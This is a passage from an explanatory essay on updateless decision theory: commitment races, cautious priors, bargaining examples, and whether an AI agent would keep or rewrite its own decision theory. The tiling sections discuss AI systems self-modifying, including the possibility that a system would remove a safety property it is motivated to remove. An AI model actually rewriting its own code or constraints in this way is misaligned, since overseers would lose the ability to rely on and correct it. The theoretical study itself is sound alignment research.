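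He makes the same point about the suggestion that an agent should learn everything and then decide which parts to use. If that decision depends on everything the agent has learned, other agents can influence the decision through any of that information. If it doesn't, the agent is ignoring some of what it learned, and must have chosen beforehand what to ignore. There are easy exceptions. An agent that expects a digit of π to matter only on a quiz show can work it out there, answer, and then forget it. But agents seldom know in advance where a piece of information will be useful.

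Soto's argument rules out a general method, but it doesn't show that every stopping time is equally bad. In the Chicken table, the driver that stops in the middle does at least as well as the others on both roads. One forum commenter proposed a similar compromise, in which an agent chooses a policy as if it knew only a little less than it does, and applies that policy only to the medium-term future. Other agents with about as much knowledge could still foresee the policy, and the policy would be less likely to be foolish, but the agent would still have to judge how much knowledge to set aside.

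Demski replied to Ngo that designers should respect human intuitions about what to be updateless about. If an AI system is too updateless, beings that its designers don't believe exist may control it, as the lizards did, but if it updates too much, it may lose opportunities to cooperate with distant agents.

### Reconstructing an earlier self

Perhaps an agent need not fix anything early. It could wait until someone threatens it, then do what it would have committed to if it had considered such threats beforehand with its present intelligence. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* gives a reason for such retroactive commitments: no agent can think through every possible commitment when it first comes into existence.

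Kokotajlo asks which parts of the agent's mind to remove when constructing this earlier self, since the agent's present intelligence includes what it has learned about such situations. If the earlier self keeps too much of this knowledge, the exercise is useless, because an agent that now knows it is likely to face threats would have committed to giving in, and so others will bully it. If the earlier self keeps too little, it will too often commit to things that look stupid in retrospect. Kokotajlo recalls various proposals for deciding what to remove, each of which failed in a different way.

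Both mistakes are possible in Chicken. Suppose the agent knows that 5 per cent of drivers are stubborn and has seen the other car keep coming. If its reconstructed self still knows that the car kept coming, it yields, and responsive drivers can exploit it. On the road where half the drivers are stubborn, a reconstructed self that has also forgotten the traffic figures goes back to guessing 1 per cent, and the agent crashes. The reconstructed self should keep the traffic figures but forget what the other car did. UDT1.01 achieves this by using the agent's beliefs from just before it saw the other driver's move. But if the agent learned about traffic by running many drivers' programs, including this one's, there may never have been a time when it knew the share of stubborn drivers but not what its opponent would do.

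Some knowledge is also much harder to remove than the sight of a car. In an example from a forum discussion of UDT2, a mathematician could forget the millionth digit of π and stay much the same, but couldn't forget that there are infinitely many primes without losing a good deal of mathematical ability. Much of what an agent needs to know about bargaining is probably more like the fact about primes. If the agent's reconstructed self has never understood that standards of fairness can conflict, that self is in no better position to make commitments than the two bargainers were.

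### Learning freely about logic

One way out is to give up updatelessness about logic but keep it about physics, as the commenter under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* proposed in December 2025. Such an agent doesn't have to choose when to stop thinking, because it can always use its latest conclusions. A bargainer of this kind would drop its vow once it understood that the other party might reasonably use the Nash solution. In 2019, Demski suspected that agents can't settle on compatible strategies without learning something about each other, but he thought that updating on logic alone might be enough.

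Soto gives another argument for this position. To predict what an agent would have done if a coin had landed differently, a predictor can run the agent's program with a false observation. If the offer depends on a digit of π instead, the agent may calculate the digit and notice that it has been misled. The predictor would have to change the result of that calculation inside the agent, and Soto knows of no principled way to identify which part of a computation calculates the digit. Being updateless about logic may therefore not be well defined.

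But the agent loses whatever it could have gained from such offers. For instance, if Garrabrant's secret bit is the result of a calculation, the agent averages 10 instead of 57.5. A commenter asked Soto why this loss matters when such offers are so unusual. Soto replied that equivalent situations might arise in bargaining, where some priors lead agents into commitment races.

Another agent's decision can be both a physical event and the output of a program. Suppose a driver in a game of Chicken has committed to daring. If it sees the other car keep coming, that is an observation, and it sticks to its policy. If it instead runs the other driver's program and finds that it always dares, it has learned a logical fact, so it yields. A rival can therefore make the driver yield by publishing a program that always dares and is simple enough for the driver to run.

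The division is unclear in other cases too. An agent that reads a digit of π off a calculator has both observed a screen and learned some mathematics. One forum commenter wanted to treat the recognition of any logical fact as an ordinary experience, which would remove the distinction. A designer could instead count everything about other agents' choices as physical, however the agent learns it, but would then have to say which calculations are about other agents.

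### Leaving other agents until last

An agent could also keep thinking but put off the subjects most likely to cause trouble. Kokotajlo, for example, proposes that a logical inductor avoid thinking about hostile agents until it has found a good bargaining strategy. This relies less on the agent's early beliefs than policy selection does, because the agent only has to recognise a dangerous subject, not estimate how common stubborn opponents are.

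*Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* describes *metacosmology*, the study of which simple physical laws give rise to intelligent life, what those beings would want and what resources they would have. It might help designers build a prior that excludes the possibility that the world is a simulation, though Kosoy thinks this could be very difficult in practice. But the knowledge could be dangerous, because potential simulators might use it for blackmail, so anyone taking up the subject would need to commit beforehand to refusing blackmail. They would have to make that commitment without the protective prior, which can only be built after the study.

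In Chicken, leaving all thought of other agents until last would be a mistake, because the driver needs to know how many drivers are stubborn. If it hasn't studied this by the time the other car appears, it has only its first guess of 1 per cent to go on. It would have to study drivers in general without studying the one it is about to meet. That is harder when there are only a few other agents, since studying them in general is nearly the same as studying each one.

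A logical inductor isn't well suited to avoiding beliefs about a particular subject either. It picks up patterns long before it can check them, so if it becomes good at predicting programs in general, it will also have expectations about a rival's program. Its designers could keep it from considering any statement that mentions the rival, but a policy based on the remaining statements might still reflect what they imply about the rival.

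Soto thinks agents might notice that some kinds of discovery are usually safe, and that superintelligent agents might notice this before getting trapped in a commitment race. He is unsure how likely this is, or how many priors would lead an agent to expect it. He also suggests that if a new AI system seemed about to make a naive commitment, its developers could have it first learn things they are already fairly sure are safe, such as how safe Pareto improvements work.

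This is probably the most practical way to order an agent's thinking, because the people who choose what comes first have already done some of that thinking. They can choose a cautious prior in the same way, so the agent doesn't have to reason its way to one. But they can only protect the agent from dangers they understand, and Soto warns that people may currently know very little relative to the complexity of interactions between superintelligences.

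## Whether a cautious prior would count as a solution within updateless decision theory

Suppose designers write a cautious prior that makes an updateless agent wait whenever it should. If they had to work out when the agent should wait before they could write the prior, they solved the problem of early commitments themselves, and the agent just carried out their answer. That is a reason to doubt the claim that UDT never had a problem with early commitments, only with bad priors.

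### Most policies are best under some prior

The complete class theorems that the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s make it easy to show that cautious priors exist. In the simplest case, there are finitely many possible worlds and policies, and each policy has a definite payoff in each world. Every policy is then optimal under some prior, unless a mixture of policies does better in every world. A mixture's payoff in a world is a weighted average of its policies' payoffs there, as if the agent picked one of them at random.

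Suppose an agent plays Chicken against a responsive driver in one possible world and a stubborn driver in the other, and let q be the prior probability of the world with the stubborn driver. Suppose also that one in ten responsive drivers can pass for stubborn, which lowers the average payoff from learning the opponent's type first.

| The agent's policy | Responsive driver | Stubborn driver | Optimal when q is |
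|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to daring | 1 | −10 | 1/46 or less |
| Learn the opponent's type first | 0.8 | −1 | 1/46 or more |
| Always yield | −1 | −1 | exactly 1 |

Learning first is worth 0.8 − 1.8q and committing is worth 1 − 11q, so a designer who wants the agent to wait can choose any q between 1/46 (about 2.2 per cent) and 1.

Always yielding is also optimal under some prior, because it ties with learning first against a stubborn driver and so isn't beaten in every world. But that prior gives responsive drivers a probability of zero, which no evidence could raise. A policy can be optimal under a prior that leaves every world possible only if no mixture of policies does at least as well in every world and better in some. Learning first meets this stricter condition.

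A policy can fail Wald's condition even if no single alternative beats it everywhere. Suppose policy A pays 10 in one world and nothing in the other, policy B does the reverse, and a compromise pays 4 in both. Whatever the prior, either A or B is worth at least 5, so UDT never chooses the compromise. That does no harm if the agent can toss a coin between A and B, which is worth 5 in both worlds. But if a predictor punishes agents that toss coins, the compromise may be the only policy that guarantees anything, and no prior will make UDT choose it. (With infinitely many worlds, the theorems need further conditions.)

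The result also depends on what counts as a world. If heads and tails are separate worlds, refusing to pay Omega is optimal under any prior that gives heads less than 1/101. If the fair coin is part of a single world, paying is worth $4,950 in that world and refusing is worth nothing, so refusing is not better under any prior.

The existence of a cautious prior is therefore weak support for UDT, since the same theorem also provides a prior for the driver that commits and crashes. To find the threshold of 1/46, someone had to know that stubborn drivers exist, what they do and how many responsive drivers can imitate them. Anyone who knows all that can program the agent to wait without using a prior.

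A prior chosen this way may also fail on the next problem. Suppose the designers set q at 3 per cent, above 1/46, and the agent moves to a road where three in ten responsive drivers can bluff. Learning first is better there only if q is above 1/16, so the agent commits. If a fifth of the drivers there are in fact stubborn, committing is worth −1.2 a game and learning first is worth 0.12.

A cautious prior would count as a solution within UDT only if the designers specified it by a general rule that doesn't refer to the cautious policy, and the agent then waited in cases they hadn't worked through. Two such rules are giving a fixed probability to unforeseen possibilities and trusting later beliefs. The fair prior in *Geometric UDT* is different, because Demski derives it from a policy the bargain has already selected.

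### A decision theory that needs its prior supplied

Demski discusses this dependence in *Coherent Care* (2026). He treats a decision problem as a function from decision procedures to worlds, so one can calculate how well each procedure does. A problem is *observation-calibrated* if the agent's probabilities at each decision match the ones the problem produces.

UDT finds the best procedure for any single problem of this kind, but only once someone supplies the prior for that problem. No single UDT procedure is best for all such problems. Causal and evidential decision theory are optimal in fewer problems, but they need only the agent's current beliefs, plus causal information for causal decision theory. Demski calls the need for a prior "a real cost" of UDT. He thinks it is a small drawback for designs that already include a prior, and a large one for an agent whose basic concepts may change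 as it learns.

Demski also thinks it unfair to blame a decision theory for acting on miscalibrated beliefs. By that standard, the driver that guessed that 1 per cent of drivers were stubborn when half were isn't a counterexample to UDT, because its beliefs about the problem were wrong. But he adds that real agents can be deeply mistaken and that many ways of learning, including Bayesian updating, aren't guaranteed to correct their mistakes. He would give up the assumption of calibration only if there were guarantees about what the agent will learn. An agent that has barely started to think is unlikely to be calibrated about anything. Blaming its prior may defend UDT as a theory of choice, but it doesn't help the people who have to build the agent.

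### The charge of delusion

In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski's Interlocutor objects to a prior that limits how much one branch of events depends on another. The Interlocutor says that unless Demski can explain why reality has the same limit, "you're simply advising people to be delusional".

The same objection applies to a prior that exaggerates the danger of committing. Suppose the designers think that 1 per cent of drivers are stubborn, but set the agent's prior at 25 per cent to make it wait. If one responsive driver in ten can bluff, they expect the agent to average 0.78 a game by waiting, compared with 0.89 if it had committed.

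The designers may answer that they aren't sure about the 1 per cent, and that half the drivers could turn out to be stubborn. If half are, waiting is worth −0.1 a game and committing −4.5. This justifies waiting if the designers give that possibility a probability above about 2.4 per cent. Their average estimate of the share of stubborn drivers is then above 1/46, so an agent with their honest beliefs would wait anyway. By their own reckoning, the exaggerated prior is therefore unnecessary if the probability is above that threshold and a mistake if it is below.

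Demski concedes, for the sake of argument, that reality doesn't forbid Lizard World or endless offers on a single coin, but he disputes the Interlocutor's claim that a learning agent ignores good reasons. If one trusts the prior, an updateless policy is at least as good as an updating one in every case. The writer of a textbook problem stipulates that the prior is correct, but nobody does that for a real agent, so a reason that comes from the prior may not be a good one.

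This reply works better for lizards than for drivers, because a designer who changes 1 per cent to 25 per cent in the driver case is overriding a considered belief. A broad prior that weights worlds by the length of the programs that generate them gives lizards some probability automatically. Nobody has examined the evidence and concluded that lizards deserve one chance in a thousand, so a designer who reduces their weight isn't overriding a belief of that kind.

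### An agent's own prior and a prior worth endorsing

The Interlocutor's charge of delusion fits poorly with his own view that priors are subjective and that an agent has to trust the one it has. On that view, an agent with a cautious prior believes that stubborn drivers are common, and it isn't deluded by its own standards. The charge can only be against its designers, who build an agent to believe something they don't.

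Demski suspects that people who call priors subjective often treat them as objective without noticing. Someone might adopt a prior over all computable worlds as a starting point for learning, and end up believing that all those worlds exist in proportion to their weights. On that view, an agent that ignored the lizards would give up a reward in a world that exists. If the weights are only a convenient starting point, the agent has much less reason to follow them.

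He himself thinks priors can be right or wrong in a sense he calls "subjectively objective", which he compares to Yudkowsky's account of morality. No coin is really fair, since it will land one way or the other, and even odds describe someone's uncertainty about it. Yet some priors are better than others for UDT. A commenter on the post also doubted that priors are purely subjective, and thought working out what they should be was part of philosophy.

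On this view, the designers can defend a cautious prior by saying that its weights reflect how much each possibility should count. They don't have to claim that the world is as dangerous as the prior implies. *Coherent Care* sketches one version, in which an agent is uncertain about what it cares about. The agent may then refuse to pay Omega because it wants to do well in the real world, and how the coin landed helps determine which world that is. Demski says he hasn't worked out the details. Weights of this kind can't be delusions, but the designers have to justify them as values. They also have to avoid endorsing whichever weights produce the policy they already wanted, or the prior will again play no part in choosing the policy.

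### Whether the agent would keep its decision theory

A property of an agent *tiles* if the agent would choose to keep it when given the chance to redesign itself. The name comes from picturing successive versions of the agent as tiles repeating across a plane. Demski and colleagues treat tiling as a test because a safety property is of little use in an AI system motivated to remove it, and because a decision theory that recommends switching to another is in some sense inconsistent, as causal decision theory is in Newcomb's problem. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* gives the usual argument from tiling to UDT: if an agent with some other theory would rewrite itself to act like UDT, its designers should have used UDT to begin with.

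In 2024, Demski called it "only a conjecture" that UDT passes this test, because he knew of no proof. He expected an agent with a broad prior to modify itself out of ignorance. He argued that if people can see that UDT has trouble learning, a rational agent that uses it can too.

The 2025 theorems assume that only outward behavior affects expected utility. Since the agent calculates expected utility from its prior, this assumption restricts the prior. A broad prior might include a world that rewards agents for rewriting their code, whatever they do afterward, and the theorems don't cover an agent with such a prior. The prior therefore helps determine whether UDT tiles, as well as how cautious it is.

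#### Alice, Bob and their successors

A commenter under Demski's post thought the conjecture was probably false, citing an example from Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* In the example, Alice and Bob each choose a successor, and each successor then decides whether to pay $1 to send $10 to the other side. Alice can choose a program that never pays, or an updateless agent that uses her prior. According to that prior, her updateless successor would almost certainly act the same way as Bob's. But Alice thinks her own choice of successor gives her no evidence about Bob's choice or about what any successor will do. She gives Bob even odds of choosing an updateless successor.

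Alice's updateless successor would pay. If it pays, Bob's updateless successor probably does too, so Alice's successor expects to gain 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4 by paying and about nothing by refusing. But Alice has the same even chance of receiving $10 whichever successor she picks. She expects $5 with the program that never pays and $4 with the updateless agent, so she chooses the program.

Alice follows evidential decision theory, so the example directly shows only that an agent who follows that theory wouldn't choose an updateless successor. The commenter thought the reasoning extends to updateless agents, because a later decision can be correlated with things that an earlier one isn't. The example also assumes that nobody can predict or observe anyone else. Finnveden notes that if Alice and Bob could see each other's successors, the updateless one would be a much better choice.

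Demski replied that one could rule out the example by assuming that an action has the same correlations as an earlier self-modification that forces it. The 2025 paper makes a similar assumption, that forcing a later action is worth the same as pretending to force it when the agent would have taken that action anyway. Alice's case violates this assumption because forcing her successor to refuse is worth $5 to her, but if an updateless successor refused of its own accord, Bob's would probably refuse too and she would get nothing.

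The commenter agreed that the assumption would defeat the example but considered it a large assumption. Suppose a person programs an early AI system to take some action. That decision is probably correlated with the decisions of other people and other evolved species. If the system instead decides on the action itself a thousand years later, when it is a superintelligence, its decision is probably correlated with those of other superintelligences. Demski thinks every tiling result needs some assumptions, so the useful question is when a theory tiles. He would count it as a success if UDT chose a reasonable successor when the assumptions fail.

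The example matters for caution because an agent that waits leaves decisions to a later self whose correlations may differ from its own. Finnveden argues that an agent like Alice would want her successor to help those she was correlated with when she chose it, and to gather evidence about who they were. The successor can still learn, but Alice has already decided whom it should try to help. A cautious prior would have to allow at least this much commitment, or imply that the correlations differ little.

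#### Trusting a later self one cannot predict

A cautious agent also has to trust its later self without knowing what that self will do. Demski and colleagues follow Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff in requiring this of a good tiling result. This requirement rules out their simplest theorem, in which one calculation fixes every choice. Choosing one action at a time is more realistic, but it creates coordination problems. In one example, an agent presses a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. It presses red if it thinks its other choice is more than two-thirds likely to be red. Similarly, an early self may commit at once if it expects its later self to waste the time gained by waiting.

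In the strongest theorem Demski and colleagues prove, the agent knows only that its later action will come from UDT's rule, but it must still judge the action's value as accurately as if it knew which action it was. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They also assume that each self-modification changes the agent's response to just one observation and can't trigger further modifications. A vow to punish every bully changes an agent's responses to many observations, so the theorem doesn't cover the kind of commitment the two bargainers made.

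Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust*, gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, according to *Understanding Trust Project Update* from January 2026. The earlier paper treated self-modifications as a separate class of actions that always work. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* allows the agent to misjudge its later choice, and proves that an error of size ε can make self-modification look better by at most ε. As the agent learns, the average error over all rounds tends to zero. The proof needs either an assumption about how the agent's choices in different situations are related or a requirement that the agent explore. But the average can tend to zero even if the error is large in the first round, when the agent might bind itself permanently, and exploring is dangerous where some actions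 can't be undone.

For programs that reason by formal proof, *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) suggests proving that proofs of safety will be available later, instead of proving safety directly. This resembles deferral, but the post isn't about UDT. Demski has since given decision theory a lower priority, according to the *Abram Demski* page of MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. He now models agents that update, using one logical inductor for human progress and another for AI progress, and asks when one should trust the other.

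### Five tests for a solution

A cautious prior would be a solution within UDT if it passed five tests. The table applies them to a fixed prior and to the kind Macé and colleagues propose, which the agent revises when it thinks of something new.

| Test | Cautious fixed prior | Revisable prior |
|---|---|---|
| The decision rule is unchanged | Yes | No, unless a fixed prior already favors making the revisions |
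| The agent still pays Omega | Yes, if the prior keeps the coin's odds near even and nothing else outweighs them | Yes, on the same conditions, if seeing the coin prompts no revision |
| The agent doesn't wish to rewrite itself | Proved under fairness assumptions | Not proved |
| The agent eventually acts on what it learns | Only if the prior limits dependence between branches | Yes for new possibilities, but not always for evidence about old ones |
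| Its caution matches the world | Only if the designers judged the dangers well | Only if the agent judges new dangers well |

A revisable prior gives up some consistency, but the loss may be small. Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, studies a decision maker who replaces his model of the world when it fails a statistical test. This breaks Bayes' rule and exposes him to sets of bets that are certain to lose money. Weinstein shows that if such changes are rare, the losses are small and the decision maker's plans stay approximately consistent. That is reassuring for an agent learning about nature, but in a commitment race opponents can cause the revisions, so they may not stay rare.

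Another example from Demski and colleagues shows that an agent can pay Omega and still act on evidence. Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent watches some practice tosses. If the agent then loses the real toss, Omega asks for $10. If it wins, Omega pays $100, provided the agent would have paid after losing. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after the practice tosses the agent actually saw, the best policy is to pay only when the probability of losing is below 10/11. After ten practice tosses that all went against it, the agent puts that probability at 11/12 and refuses. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the best policy is to pay whatever the practice tosses showed. UDT therefore follows the evidence in the first case but ignores it in the second, with the same prior in both.

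The same distinction affects whether a fixed prior's caution can fade when it isn't needed. Suppose a driver's prior assigns 95 per cent probability to a quiet road, where 1 per cent of drivers are stubborn, and 5 per cent to a dangerous one, where half are. On average, it puts the chance that an opponent is stubborn at about 3.5 per cent, so it waits at first. Once it has seen enough traffic to recognise the quiet road, it commits, provided the other drivers predict what it will do after seeing that traffic. A driver whose prior simply gives every opponent a 3.5 per cent chance of being stubborn also waits at first, but it keeps waiting on the quiet road and loses about 0.11 a game.

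Designers can make the caution in a fixed prior respond to evidence by expressing it as uncertainty about which world the agent is in. This works only for worlds they thought to include in the prior. A revisable prior lets the agent add a missing world when it discovers one, but by then the agent may already have made a commitment it can't undo.
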